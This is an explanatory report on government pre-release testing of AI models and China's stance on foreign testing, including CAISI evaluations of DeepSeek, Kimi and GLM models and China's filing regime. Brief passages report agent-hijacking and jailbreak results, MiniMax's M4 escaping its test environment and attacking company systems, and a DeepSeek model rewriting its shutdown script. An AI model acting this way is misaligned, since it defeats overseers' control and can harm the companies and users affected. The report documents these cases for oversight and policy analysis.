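# Whether China would let foreign governments test its unreleased AI models

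## Government testing before release, and China's position outside it

In pre-release testing, someone other than the developer examines an AI model before the developer offers it to the public. The United States and Britain each have a government body that does this for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers take part by choice.

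China has its own frontier developers. DeepSeek, probably the best known abroad, shook financial markets in January 2025 with its R1 model. But no foreign government is publicly known to have tested a Chinese model before its release. A confidential arrangement is possible, since governments publish little about such testing even when it is done between allies.

The timing of tests matters because Chinese companies release many of their models as open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model, and then run or alter the model without its developer. Foreign governments can test such a model freely once it is released, and the American testing body has done so. But by then a bad result comes too late to change what the company released, and nobody can recall the copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

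Several things might explain the gap. China has its own checks before launch, controls exports of some AI technology, and limits the transfer of certain data abroad. Foreign access to its technology also raises national security questions, and it isn't clear what a Chinese company would gain from such a test.

### What a government tester does

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to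 fit the Trump administration's AI policy, and a spokesperson described them as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major American frontier developers were taking part.

The developer gives the evaluators a version of the model before launch. The evaluators set it tasks in areas where a capable model could do serious harm, mainly hacking, biology and chemical weapons. They might ask it to find and exploit a software flaw and see how far it gets. The developer hears the results and decides what to change, and CAISI cannot block a release.

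According to NIST, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators want to measure what a model can do without these refusals because someone may later find a way around them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, though NIST did not say how many took place before launch.

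The agreements' stated purposes include prompting developers to improve their products and giving the government a clear picture of "the state of international AI competition". An American company can easily accept the second purpose, but a Chinese company would conclude from it that the tester works for the other side in that competition.

The American arrangements have changed considerably since May, mostly toward secrecy. In an executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to design a second voluntary scheme, this one about hacking ability. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted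 partners get them, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The order rules out reading any of this as a mandatory license. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside party able to catch errors.

That same month, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviews, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The administration settled the details of the hacking tests by early August but did not immediately explain what it would measure or how it would report results, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The administration later declined to give key documents on the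 scheme to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director and was still publishing nothing. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The newest commitment is to private auditing rather than government testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors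 to ‘monitor model safety’*.

These changes make an American test less attractive to a Chinese developer than it was in 2024. A public result to show customers is one of the few things a foreign company could gain from such a test, and CAISI no longer publishes results. The newer scheme runs through an intelligence agency, so a Chinese company seems unlikely to join it voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests the most advanced models before release, might be an easier partner.

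### Four levels of access

How much a tester learns and how much risk the developer takes both depend on what the developer hands over. There are roughly four levels of access, each riskier for the developer than the one before.

The lowest level of access is through an API, where the tester uses the model over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers. That is enough to put thousands of questions to the model and score the answers. This poses little risk to the developer, which can log every query and cut the connection at any time, though a determined user can collect the answers and train a rival model on them. The tester also takes a risk if its questions are secret, because they end up in the developer's logs.

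The next level of access is an API with reduced safeguards. The tester connects the same way, but the model refuses less, so the tester sees something much closer to its real ability. The developer is then running a version that will help with requests no customer is allowed to make, so a stolen password does more damage.

At the third level, the testers work under supervision on the developer's premises. They can see things that are usually unavailable through an API, such as the model's unedited reasoning, its internal activity while it answers, or records of how the company trained it. The weights stay on site, but the testers will remember some of what they saw, and a company with trade secrets in its training methods will worry about that more than about the weights.

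Custody of the weights is the highest level. The tester runs a copy of the model on its own machines, where it can retrain the model to see how easily the safeguards can be removed, and where the developer can't watch the tests. For the developer, this is close to giving the product away, because it can't recover a copy that leaks or that the tester passes on.

CAISI's agreements reach the second level. Testing in classified settings suggests more than an ordinary API connection, because classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, but NIST has not said whether the government ever holds the weights. More access doesn't automatically produce better findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examined how to make the results useful after leading AI companies promised outside evaluators a view of their operations. The second level probably gives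 a tester most of what it needs to find out whether a model can help with an attack, without moving the weights.

### The network of institutes, and CnAISDA

China attended the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, where governments first took up AI testing. It signed a declaration there, along with the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries, that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes at the same summit. A year later, a group of governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which did not include China.

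The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain has coordinated it since the members changed the name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The members collaborate on the science of evaluation, not on access to one another's models, so China's absence doesn't by itself explain why no foreign government tests Chinese models. It does mean that Chinese evaluators don't take part when the members work out common methods, and a test result is more useful when both sides accept the method behind it.

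China's counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The fullest account, from the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment, is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews. It describes the association as a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Tsinghua University in Beijing is at its center, and the association's listed address and phone number are Tsinghua's. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

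The China Center for Information Industry Development is unlike the association's other members. It belongs to the industry ministry, had done little on AI before, and has an arm that serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suspect that it is there to provide administrative support, or to speak for industrial development among members who care more about safety. A Western security official deciding what to share with the association would probably still notice its presence.

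The association's main job is to represent China in talks abroad, including talks with foreign institutes. It has people suited to this work, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, who has warned publicly that AI could eliminate humanity, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, seems to be closely involved, although the association's website doesn't mention her. The association's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not determine the exact relationship.

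They also concluded that CnAISDA was not set up to test frontier models itself, as the British and American institutes do. They saw some logic in this, because a loose network lets Beijing avoid choosing a winner among rival institutions and lets China join discussions of AI risk without putting binding safety requirements on its own companies. Several members do run evaluations. Some check for output that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image, and others check whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, much as a Western institute would. The quality of this work was sometimes hard to judge.

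That was the position in June 2025, four months after the launch, and it may have changed since. A more recent account, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), refers to a "safety-evaluation ecosystem". The phrase is thin evidence, but it sounds more like the scattered arrangement of 2025 than like one national testing body. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* also lists safety evaluation among the kinds of work for which China is short of leading chips, so a new Chinese testing body would have to compete for computing power with the developers it was meant to examine.

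If the finding still holds, a foreign government that approached CnAISDA about testing an unreleased model would be talking to well-connected scholars and former officials who don't have the model and have no evident power to make a company provide it.

### Reciprocity, and three questions that are easy to confuse

An arrangement between China and a Western government could involve reciprocity, in which each side gives access of comparable value to what it receives, or one-sided access, in which one side's unreleased models are open to the other's testers but not the reverse. The United States and China currently have neither, at least in public.

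"Comparable value" is the difficult part of the first definition. A week of API access to a leading model is worth more than a week with one that is some months behind, and access is worth little to a side that has nobody equipped to use it. If CnAISDA can't test models, China would have to name another body to receive the access it gets in return, perhaps one of the association's members.

At least three explanations fit the empty record, and each needs its own evidence. The record therefore doesn't show that China forbids foreign testing.

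One question is whether Chinese law allows a Chinese developer to give a foreign government any access to an unreleased model. The answer depends on China's rules on AI services, technology exports and data, and it may well differ between API access and a copy of the weights.

Another possible explanation is that Chinese developers have little commercial reason to let foreign governments test their models. American companies that work with CAISI are dealing with their own government, which can buy from them, regulate them or make it harder for them to do business. DeepSeek has no such relationship with Washington or London. It is also possible that no foreign government has ever asked.

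A government can stop foreign access to AI models even when no law prohibits it, and Washington recently tried to do so with a close ally. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's institute before release, then reversed itself by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even if its lawyers found no rule against a foreign test, a Chinese developer would want to know what officials thought before agreeing to one.

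## What foreigners can already test, and what Chinese developers disclose

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so foreign governments can test them after release without asking the developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes one such test, of a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's staff downloaded the model's weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers under CAISI's control, without using Z.ai's API. Z.ai therefore had no record of the questions and could not cut the test short, and it may have learned of the test only from the published results.

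CAISI can hold a Chinese model's weights, the highest level of access, but only after release. It tested the American models in the same assessment through an API, though with help from their developers, because the capability tests ran without the models' usual filters. CAISI did not remove the refusals trained into any of the models, even GLM-5.2, although anyone with the weights can do so. It acknowledges that its misuse figures are therefore a lower bound.

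The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, and CAISI has published at least five since September 2025.

### CAISI's evaluations, from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

CAISI first evaluated three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025, compares them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in hacking and software engineering.

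DeepSeek did worse on security. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on leading American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

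In December, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on November 6. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release. It solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5, but it narrowly beat GPT-5 on a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, by 93.1% to 91.8%. Few people had adopted it, and after a month it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

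The most debated evaluation was of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April on nine benchmarks in five fields. It published the results on May 1 and estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The scores below include two of the three American models CAISI used for comparison.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
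| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
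| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

To convert such scores into months, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model *i* a single ability number θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty number δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then put abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

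V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. The American model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

Two more evaluations followed in July. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on June 16, was probably the most capable open-weight model up to then. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. It also did much better on security than DeepSeek's models had. No publicly available hijacking attack worked on it, though CAISI's own automated attacks were more successful. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but when CAISI gave it ten tasks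 that required building working attacks, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of them.

CAISI and Britain's institute assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly, and the timing was new. Moonshot launched the model on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in between, on July 23. The testers had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop any of them.

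ExploitBench has 41 tasks built around real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 tasks. But the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on this benchmark alone, because the way the model was hosted limited what the testers could run.

Both July reports appeared after officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public reports. The pause evidently did not cover Chinese models already on the market, at least at first.

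### Objections to the eight-month estimate

DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. In the table, V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six benchmarks and more than 30 points behind on the other three. Two of those, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public, so DeepSeek can't examine the questions its model did badly on.

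Testers have good reason to keep questions private, since public ones end up online and then in training data, and a model can score well on them because it has seen the answers. CAISI also guarded against the suspicion of cherry-picking by fixing its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a mistake in its setup. The hacking benchmark, where V4 Pro was furthest behind, draws on a public platform, so secrecy can't explain the whole gap.

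The weighting is easier to criticize. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks probably counted for much more than any one of the three in mathematics, where V4 Pro was almost level. The hacking score was also partly an estimate. Someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics could use the same results to argue for a much shorter lag.

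CAISI's choice of comparison models matters most for its claims about cost. It excluded American models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or much more expensive per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, so the comparison did not embarrass DeepSeek, if that was the aim.

The AI news site The Decoder raised a different objection in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suggesting that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It pointed out that an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. That disputes the trend, but a steady gap could still be eight months long, and CAISI doesn't claim in its text that the gap is widening. Suspecting a political agenda is fair, given how the Commerce Department presented the first DeepSeek evaluation,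 but the GLM-5.2 results were more favorable to a Chinese company than propaganda would have been.

Eight months is best read as a rough figure for one model on one mix of tasks. Ten weeks later, CAISI used a similar method on GLM-5.2 and got shorter estimates.

### What a test after release can't do

CAISI published its evaluation of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's weights became public, and its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking five weeks after. CAISI could have warned users about an alarming result, but it was too late to affect either release.

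Kimi K3 came closest to an exception. Moonshot had not yet released the weights when the results came out, so it could have withheld them if the model had proved more dangerous. Nobody could have required it to, and the testers had about a week. Even so, the case suggests that a foreign government with little more than a customer's access can do useful testing after a developer launches a model online and before it releases the weights.

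A tester who has only the released model also can't examine any stronger or less restricted versions that the company may be using internally. And the tester can't ask how the company made the model. NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 through its own service, lists the size of the training data and how Moonshot collected and labeled it as undisclosed. If K3 did suspiciously well on a benchmark, an outsider could not find out whether the questions had been in its training data.

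Downloaded weights also lack the filters that a company runs around its own service, and those filters can change test results considerably. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of tests without such filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A government would want to test both the bare weights, to see what an attacker could get, and the API, to see what ordinary customers get.

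### Delayed weights and withheld capabilities

All of this depends on Chinese developers continuing to release their best weights soon after launch. In late 2026 two of them attached conditions.

MiniMax launched M4 in early December. In its launch post, the company said the model has 2.74 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and described it as "at the intelligence frontier of both Chinese and open-source models". Customers could use it immediately through the API. MiniMax plans to release the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). On December 5, Artificial Analysis still listed M4 as a closed model, according to *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), from the Chinese technology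 site IT Home (IT之家). MiniMax was already developing the successor, M4.1, by then.

MiniMax normally takes a few weeks to release a model's weights after launch. It launched an earlier model, M2.7, on March 18 (CnTechPost, *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities*, 2026) and released the weights 25 days later (CnTechPost, *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model*, 2026). But the release of M4's weights now depends on the outcome of a safety evaluation. In July, The Next Web's *MiniMax is building China’s biggest AI model yet* relayed a report that the company planned to open-source a model of 2.7 trillion parameters in the third quarter. If that model was M4, the weights are more than two months overdue, though nothing shows that safety was the reason.

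The capabilities that MiniMax has removed matter more to a foreign tester than the wait. During development, M4 found and patched many unknown, serious flaws in widely used software. It also escaped its test environment, attacked the company's own systems, and broke some published encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and will offer them separately to "compliant domestic research institutions", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). So even when the weights come out, CAISI and its British counterpart will be testing a weaker model than selected Chinese institutions can use. Much of what is missing is probably the hacking ability that the US and British governments most want to measure.

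MiniMax also has an internal model, MIM, for which it offers neither weights nor an API. The cryptocurrency news site CoinLab, a weak source for this, reported in *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) that MIM had solved 55 of 94 open problems in a public code-breaking challenge. MiniMax says the schemes MIM broke are research designs and competition entries, not the standards that protect everyday traffic. Qualified researchers can request access by email. CoinLab doesn't mention a nationality requirement for MIM, and an application from a Western institute would be an easy way to find out whether one exists.

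DeepSeek took a more formal approach, publishing a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks on December 3. It names four: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. The fullest account is *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), from the financial news outlet Yicai. DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights, because its own filters aren't included with the weights. For every model whose weights it plans to release, it will test for all four risks with those filters off.

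The company then places the model in one of three tiers for each area:

- L1 models are less capable than the best open-weight model available. DeepSeek may release the weights once they pass its safety evaluation.
- L2 models match or exceed the best open-weight model but fall short of the leading closed ones. They need a further risk analysis, strict safeguards, and approval from an internal ethics committee.
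- L3 models match or exceed the leading closed models. Their weights stay private unless DeepSeek documents a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reported in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management, safety, legal and product teams, among others. It can bring in outside experts when it sees a need.

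How much this will restrict releases depends on which level DeepSeek assigns its models. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, which would put V4 Pro well short of L3 in that area. The strictest rule may not apply until DeepSeek has nearly caught up with the American companies. But DeepSeek does the measuring itself, and its scores for V4 Pro were higher than CAISI's. Under this scheme, a developer that rates its models highly would face tighter limits on releasing them.

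The tiers are also relative to rivals' open-weight models, so the threshold for L2 rises each time a rival releases a stronger one. DeepSeek may then release more without committee approval, even though the danger is no smaller. The policy is voluntary, and Liu Xiaojie, who wrote the Yicai account, doubted whether companies would keep such promises once doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

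DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. But if it builds an L3 model and keeps the weights private, foreign governments will be able to use its most dangerous system only through the API, with the company's filters on and its staff able to read the questions. They will then need DeepSeek's help to learn what CAISI now learns without it. Ma reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also announced new restrictions meant to curb misuse, but did not say whether these affect the weights.

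### What developers publish about safety

Chinese developers don't publish enough to make up for the loss of access. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 compares its findings with Z.ai's on each subject. Z.ai had published strong claims about the model's coding ability but nothing on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that only nine of 857 models had a published safety result at launch.

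Such a count misses tests that some developers run without publishing, though those tests are of little use to a foreign government. DeepSeek had completed an unpublished evaluation of frontier risks by September 2025, according to a South China Morning Post story relayed by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. The story relied on unnamed sources, and nobody outside DeepSeek seems to know what the evaluation covered or when it took place.

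Experts quoted by DIGITIMES said Chinese companies keep quiet about AI risks because Beijing is alert to the dangers and the companies don't want to shake the market's confidence. Sarah Sun, who directs the nonprofit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, said OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish risk reports partly because it helps them raise money.

The December announcements fit that explanation less well. MiniMax volunteered that its model had attacked the company's own systems, which many Western developers would be reluctant to disclose. DeepSeek published its rules for judging risk, but not the results. The authorities may have become more relaxed about such disclosures, or the companies may have found that a frightening model is good advertising. The favorable coverage in Global Times suggests that officials did not mind.

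### What a developer would gain or lose from a foreign test

The most obvious gain from testing before release is trust abroad. The 94% jailbreak figure gave foreign companies a reason to avoid DeepSeek, which could have fixed the problem before launch if it had been warned privately. Z.ai can show customers an American government finding that no public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. But Z.ai gave CAISI nothing it hadn't already posted online, which weakens the case for cooperating earlier.

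Sales don't seem to depend much on official approval. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing sites rose nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's first report. The Decoder noted that Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, had built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, largely because it was cheaper. Approval probably matters more to banks, hospitals and government offices than to programmers. It would also matter more for closed models, because customers who can't run a model on their own machines have to trust the company that does. If developers keep more weights private, outside tests should become more commercially valuable.

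Free expertise from foreign governments is of limited value to Chinese developers. Government testers are most useful where they know things that the developer doesn't, such as how biological weapons work or how intelligence services break into networks, but American and British officials would be least willing to discuss those subjects with a Chinese company. For other subjects, developers can use Concordia AI or private evaluators. MiniMax has promised third-party evaluations of M4, and nothing suggests that it needs a foreign government for them.

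DeepSeek and Alibaba tend to favor outside scrutiny in their public statements. ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek defends open weights partly by arguing that they let outsiders inspect how its models behave. According to a news item carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, both companies have argued that leading AI firms should adopt independent verification. Neither statement mentions foreign governments, and favoring verification in principle is easier than letting a rival power's officials test a model before launch.

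Bad publicity is the risk with the clearest precedent. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's tasks include assessing what the administration calls "adversary AI". A developer that gave it early access would be supplying material for another such statement, which might come out the day the model launched. Z.ai would also have to answer to shareholders, since it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It was worth about $65 billion by July.

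The risk of leaks depends on which version is tested. Ordinary API access to a model that goes on sale next week reveals little. The unrestricted M4 is riskier to share because it can find unknown flaws in widely used software. A foreign tester would learn how good China's hacking tools have become, and could keep any flaws the model found secret and use them later. MiniMax would therefore be unwise to allow such testing, even if it were legal.

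Trouble with its own government may be the hardest risk for a Chinese developer to manage, because the American and Chinese governments want opposite things from the same model. CAISI counts it as a fault when a model repeats the Communist Party's positions. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A developer that changed these answers to satisfy the American testers could fail the Chinese evaluators, who check for output that harms the country's image. The developer needs Chinese approval to offer the service to the public at home.

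## China's own checks before release: filing and security assessment

Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public in China, it must complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The filing requires a security assessment, which tests the service against Chinese requirements. This process is the closest thing China has to government testing before release. Its rules might well include a ban on showing unreleased models to foreigners, and its assessments might well produce test results that China could trade for Western ones.

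### Which services have to file

The duty to file comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by the CAC and six other central government agencies. The measures took effect on August 15 of that year and apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Access through an API counts as a service, so the rules also cover companies that sell only to programmers.

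Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a model, test it and use it internally for as long as it likes without filing. MIM, the code-breaking model that MiniMax keeps to itself, seems to fall under this exemption.

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures don't define. A chatbot that will discuss politics with anyone surely qualifies, while a tool that reads X-rays for hospitals may not.

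The Measures regulate services and don't mention publishing weights, so they may not cover a company that publishes a model's weights on Hugging Face without running a service in China.

### From application to launch

Article 17 names only algorithm filing, an older procedure that the CAC introduced in 2022 for recommendation systems such as video feeds. The company submits details of its algorithm and a self-assessment online within ten working days of starting the service. Regulators then have 30 working days to accept or reject the filing. The process is mostly paperwork and doesn't delay a launch.

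The filing process for generative AI services can delay a service's launch. The CAC developed it separately after the Measures took effect, and the Measures list no required documents, set no deadline for the regulator and give no grounds for refusal. Article 17 doesn't specify that the security assessment must come before launch, but regulators apply it that way, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pre-launch requirement.

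The developer applies to the CAC's office in its province. It submits a form, a security assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the documents, usually tries out the model, and sends the case to the CAC in Beijing, which can run its own tests and makes the final decision. The process commonly takes several months. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model can usually complete a simpler registration with the provincial office instead.

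The CAC publishes the names of services that have completed filing, but not of those it has turned down. A developer whose model does badly will normally fix it and try again, so outsiders can't easily tell a refusal from a delay.

Article 17 also covers changes to an existing filing, and the national standard described below calls for a new in-house assessment after each important update. This may be how Chinese companies release new versions every few weeks, a pace they could hardly keep up if each version needed a new filing.

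The developer does much of the testing itself or hires an evaluator, and officials check the work. Under Article 19, the developer must give inspectors technical help and explain, on request, where its training data came from, how it labeled the data and how its algorithm works. If it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, regulators can suspend the service.

### The tests in the national standard

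The details are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on November 1, 2025. It is a recommended standard, which companies don't strictly have to follow, but its introduction says that it supports filing, so a company that wants approval has good reason to comply. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

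The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or age.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health.
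- Two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

The assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to bring out these problems and updates it at least once a month. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. A third holds at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Without this third bank, a developer could pass the assessment by making its model refuse to discuss China.

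| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
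| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

The training data gets more attention than it does in most Western tests. If more than 5% of a sample from a website or other source is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer can't use that source. Assessors also look for personal information in a random sample of at least 4,000 items and check whether the people concerned gave consent. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and change their models so fast.

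The standard's 90% pass mark applies to what the model itself produces, before any further processing, so filters that block bad answers before they reach the user shouldn't count. This brings the standard closer to Western practice, since CAISI also prefers to test models without their filters.

### An example with the standard's numbers

A developer building a bank of exactly 2,000 questions needs at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions (850 + 280), and the developer can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

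The developer draws 1,000 questions at random, and reviewers judge 930 of the answers acceptable, or 93%. The software check gives a similar result, so the model passes this part. It also passes the next part, refusing 288 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, or 96%. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions that it should answer, or 6%, and the limit is 5%. The model fails because it has to meet every requirement.

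The developer now has to make the model less cautious, but only slightly. If the model answers four more of the 300 questions it should refuse, it drops to 284 refusals and fails that test instead.

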